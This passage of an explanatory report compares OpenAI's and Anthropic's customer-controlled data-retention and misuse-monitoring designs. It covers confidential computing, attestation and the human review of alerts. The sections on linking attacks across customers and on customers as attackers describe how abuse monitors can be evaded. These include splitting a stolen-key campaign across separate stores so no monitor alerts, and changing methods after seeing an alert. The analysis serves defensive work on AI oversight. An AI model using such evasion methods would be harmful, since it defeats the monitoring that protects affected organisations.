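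Large, heavily regulated businesses strongly influenced the design. Help Net Security reports that eight members of a security group for major US banks spent months working on it with Anthropic. They specified who should hold the data and the keys, what automated review could access, and when a person could look at the data. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe tried the system before the public beta.

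### The two systems compared

The table compares the version of each system that gives the customer most control.

| | OpenAI: ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Anthropic: EFS with every option on |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the text | The customer | The customer, for 30 days |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer |
| Who sees an alert | The customer sees all of it, OpenAI only its category and severity | The customer gets a Safety Case, Anthropic an alert and other metadata |
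| Who can act on it | OpenAI can act against the account, and the customer can investigate and appeal | The customer decides how to respond and reports back |
| Who pays | The customer provides the storage | Anthropic charges nothing, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage, data transfer and key management |
| What is exempt | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse, and some API features | Some API features, and data that the law requires Anthropic to keep |

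Turow told Metz that he expected the storage fees to be "immaterial" compared with customers' other cloud costs. The loss of features may matter more. Under EFS, Anthropic does not accept batches of requests or run its managed agents, which keep a record of their work on its servers. EFS also does not cover uploaded files or the code-running tool, and customers cannot rely on the API to block them. A programmer who uploads a confidential file could leave a copy with Anthropic without realising it.

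Flagged sessions may be another exception. Anthropic says in its API documentation that it may keep the text of a flagged session for up to two years, regardless of the customer's arrangement. But Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the text reaches the customer's storage. Both statements could be true if the two-year period covers only exchanges that the real-time classifiers flag before the transfer. A law firm would need Anthropic to confirm this.

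CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, who said in August that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. Within two weeks, Anthropic announced a system that also fits his description of OpenAI's. The main remaining difference is that Anthropic or a cloud provider stores a business's Fable conversations by default, whereas an approved OpenAI customer normally keeps zero data retention (ZDR) unless OpenAI withdraws it.

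### The months before Anthropic's system was ready

From 1 September, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with full ZDR while they waited for EFS. Anthropic later added Fable 5.2 to this exemption, which covered customers' own internal business applications. Some companies that build products on Claude could also extend it to their business customers. Real-time classifiers still checked every request, and Anthropic could withdraw the exemption, for example if it discovered misuse.

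The 30-day rule had applied to these customers for only 12 weeks. The exemption then lasted about 12 weeks before the public beta opened, and on Amazon Bedrock it continues until 31 December 2026. After that, Amazon will keep all traffic to these models for up to 30 days so that automated systems can search it for abuse.

In August, Anthropic had described stored data as essential for detecting sophisticated attacks, so the exemption meant accepting a risk it had recently judged too high. Limiting the exemption mainly to internal use reduced that risk, because strangers could not reach the model through a public product. The limit gave less protection against stolen keys, one of Anthropic's main reasons for wanting the data. If a thief used an exempt customer's key and no single request triggered a classifier, Anthropic would have had no stored conversations to search for a pattern of misuse.

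### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Customer-controlled storage protects text only after the model has answered. While the model is working, the provider's computers must process a readable copy. Under ordinary ZDR, the customer relies on the provider's promise not to read or save that copy.

Confidential computing replaces part of that promise with a technical barrier. Special processors set aside an isolated area of memory, encrypt its contents, and block access by other programs on the same machine. Even the machine's administrator should see only scrambled data. The processor can decrypt a prompt inside the isolated area, run the model on it, and encrypt the answer before sending it back.

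A customer far away also needs to know that this protected area exists and contains the right software. Remote attestation provides the evidence in four steps:

1. The processor calculates a digital fingerprint of the software in the isolated area. Changing even one character of the program would produce a different fingerprint.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
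3. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program.
4. If they match, the customer's computer opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the isolated area and sends the prompt.

Even with attestation, the customer has to trust the manufacturer's chip and its signing key, and researchers have found serious flaws in such hardware before. A matching fingerprint also proves only which program is running. Attestation would still succeed if the approved program secretly copied every prompt to a log, so it is of little use unless someone independent inspects the program.

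Other companies already use this approach. Meta built a system called Private Processing so that AI could summarise WhatsApp messages without Meta or WhatsApp having access to them. Apple takes a similar approach to Siri requests that it processes on its servers.

### What Private Inference adds

On 25 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a small group of companies was testing Private Inference, which applies confidential computing to OpenAI's models. Metz reports that it would hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even while the company's technology processes them. OpenAI has not announced a date for a wider launch. The project's lead, Shekar, said the company was acquiring more confidential computing capacity to expand the trial.

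IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a Chinese news report, notes that OpenAI had not disclosed the technical details, trial customers or price, so outsiders cannot yet tell what the isolated area contains or who will inspect the software.

For misuse detection, the most important detail is where the safety classifiers run. If OpenAI cannot read a prompt, a classifier outside the isolated area cannot read it either, so the classifier has to run inside, next to the model, and send out only a decision or an alert. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, an OpenAI conference talk, Tetali argues that this kind of technology can improve both privacy and safety.

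Attestation could make monitoring more trustworthy. A customer could check that the monitor reports only the category and severity of an alert, as OpenAI promises. If the monitor ran in the customer's own cloud account, the AI company could check that nobody there had altered it. But the same isolation would prevent OpenAI's engineers from studying a new jailbreak while an attacker was using it.

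### Linking attacks on different customers

An attacker with stolen keys from several organisations can split a campaign across those organisations. A provider that stores all the text can search across every customer for similar requests, but if each customer has its own store, a monitor that reads one store at a time will find only part of the campaign.

In the earlier example of 14 suspicious requests spread over seven accounts, the monitor could detect the attacker only by linking the accounts. If those accounts belong to seven customers with separate data stores, none of the customers' monitors raises an alert, and the AI company has no records to compare.

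The company could recover the lost information without seeing any text if each monitor sent it a numerical score. Each request in the example doubled the odds of an attack. The two requests in each store therefore multiply the odds by 4, and the seven scores together multiply them by

4⁷ = 16,384.

This raises the estimate to 62%, the same as if one monitor had read all 14 requests. The company would still need a reason to connect the seven accounts, such as a shared internet address. It would also constantly receive information about customers who had done nothing wrong, and some of those customers might not accept this.

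Both companies say they want to detect this kind of activity. OpenAI lists coordination between accounts among the risks its system addresses, and Anthropic says EFS preserves the safety benefits of monitoring "across time and accounts". Neither company explains in its announcement whether this includes accounts belonging to different customers. The metadata Anthropic receives might allow some comparison, but an attack that stays below the threshold in every store would produce no Safety Case to compare.

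### Human review by the customer

Anthropic acknowledges that a human reviewer can help by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. Under EFS that reviewer works for the customer, who often has information that the text lacks. If a bank's programmer asks for an attack on the payment system, an Anthropic reviewer cannot tell whether the request is authorised, but a colleague on the bank's security team can check the schedule of planned tests or phone the programmer's manager.

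However, the bank's reviewer has probably never seen the other attacks that Anthropic's investigators have studied, so may mistake a technique Anthropic would recognise from an earlier campaign for an odd but harmless experiment. Small companies may have nobody to review what the monitor flags. If a company sends 10,000 requests a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000, its staff have ten false alarms a day to check, which takes two and a half hours at 15 minutes each. The real false alarm rate may be much lower, since the systems look for patterns across requests, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published it.

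Gogia told CBINEWS that ZDR moves the burden of gathering evidence to the customer. He added that OpenAI's system is a way to detect misuse but does not give a business a full record for investigating an incident. A customer that wants such a record has to keep its own.

OpenAI has a related problem because it can act against an account after seeing only an alert's category and severity. Most alerts about rare kinds of misuse are likely to be wrong. Suspending accounts quickly will interrupt legitimate businesses, but waiting for the customer's explanation gives a real attacker more time.

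### Examples for repairing the safeguards

Anthropic needs an example of each new jailbreak to make its rapid-response repairs. Through EFS, it can learn that an attack seems to have succeeded, but not what the attacker wrote. Anthropic has also promised not to train classifiers on the stored text, which rules out even an automated process that never shows the text to anyone.

This promise matters to customers because a classifier trained on a merger plan could in theory retain traces of it. But the promise also means that a jailbreak that defeats the real-time classifiers at one bank might keep working at every other customer until Anthropic learns about the technique elsewhere or persuades the bank to share the prompt. OpenAI explicitly allows customers to share text to support an investigation into confirmed abuse.

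Sharing only the attacker's prompt may be easier than sharing a whole conversation, particularly if the attacker was an outsider with a stolen key. But the prompt could still include names of internal systems or pieces of the bank's code, and the bank's lawyers may take days to approve its release. Since Anthropic can often retrain and test a classifier within hours, the bank's decision could become the slowest part of the repair.

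### When the customer is the attacker

Both designs work best when the customer is the victim. A hospital whose key has been stolen has every reason to read an alert, cancel the key and tell the AI company what happened.

If the customer itself is misusing the model, its incentives are reversed. The attackers would learn from a Safety Case that the monitor had detected them, and perhaps which conversations had exposed them. They could then change their methods, report the case as a false alarm or move to another provider. The same could happen on a smaller scale if a member of the team that reviews the cases were misusing the model. An outsider who took over the company's cloud account might be able to read the alerts, delete the stored records or cut off the monitor's access to them.

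Several features reduce these risks. The AI company also receives a signal, so a customer cannot hide an alert just by ignoring it. Only eligible companies can use either system, which should exclude most criminals who register a false business. The sealed format of Anthropic's records should stop a dishonest employee from reading colleagues' conversations, and perhaps from editing a record without detection. Anthropic requires customers on Amazon Bedrock to use EFS before they get wider access for cybersecurity work, so the accounts that could do the most damage there have to be monitored.

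None of this lets the AI company settle a disagreement with a customer about an alert. If an alert suggests that a customer is developing a cyberattack and the customer replies that it was an authorised test, the company cannot check the conversation. It has to accept the explanation, ask the customer to disclose the conversation, or end the service based only on a category and a severity rating. Under the original 30-day rule, investigators could have read the conversation.

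### Whether "zero data retention" is a fair name

MindStudio, which sells software for building AI applications, objects to the name because Anthropic keeps standing permission to read the stored data. It considers the arrangement closer to "zero data custody". Exame makes a similar but milder point, that zero retention here does not mean no record exists.

The criticism is largely right about the records. Under the older form of ZDR, which Anthropic now calls "Legacy ZDR", customers did not have to store prompts and answers either. EFS requires a 30-day archive that Anthropic's software can read. Gogia said of OpenAI's system that nothing can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. OpenAI likewise told Axios that it needs some context over time to detect risks.

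The "read access" belongs to an automated system. Anthropic says its employees cannot review the conversations, and on Bedrock, Amazon runs the scans. A bank whose rules forbid outsiders from storing or reading client files is better off than under the June policy. A customer that wanted no archive anywhere has gained much less, because an intruder in its cloud account could now find 30 days of encrypted records.

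The change also means that a court cannot order Anthropic to hand over customers' text, because Anthropic does not have it. This would have protected EFS customers from an order like the one OpenAI received in 2025. A court could still order a customer to preserve and produce its own records, possibly including the Safety Cases, but the customer would then take part in the case and could argue for limits itself.

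### Evidence that the systems work

No published independent evidence shows that either system detects real attacks. In their announcements, OpenAI and Anthropic explain why single-request checks miss some campaigns, but give no detection rates, false-alarm rates or detection times. Anthropic's announcement includes praise from many companies, most of which describe the control they have over their data. This is good evidence that the design meets customers' needs, but the companies had no obvious way to judge how many attacks it would miss.

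The closest research evidence, the simulated test of monitors that combine signals from many conversations, supports the idea behind both systems. But it does not show how well the idea works when each customer has a separate store and the AI company cannot read what the monitor finds.

Gogia thinks the architecture is feasible, because security companies have worked with derived signals for a generation, and says the difficulty is verifying it. Customers are well placed to help with this. With the provider's agreement, a bank could run a simulated stolen-key attack on its own account. Because the bank would have written the attack itself, it could publish the results without exposing any client's data, whereas Anthropic could never share the conversations behind its own detection figures. Several banks would have to run parts of the same simulated campaign at once to test whether the systems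 can link attacks on different customers.
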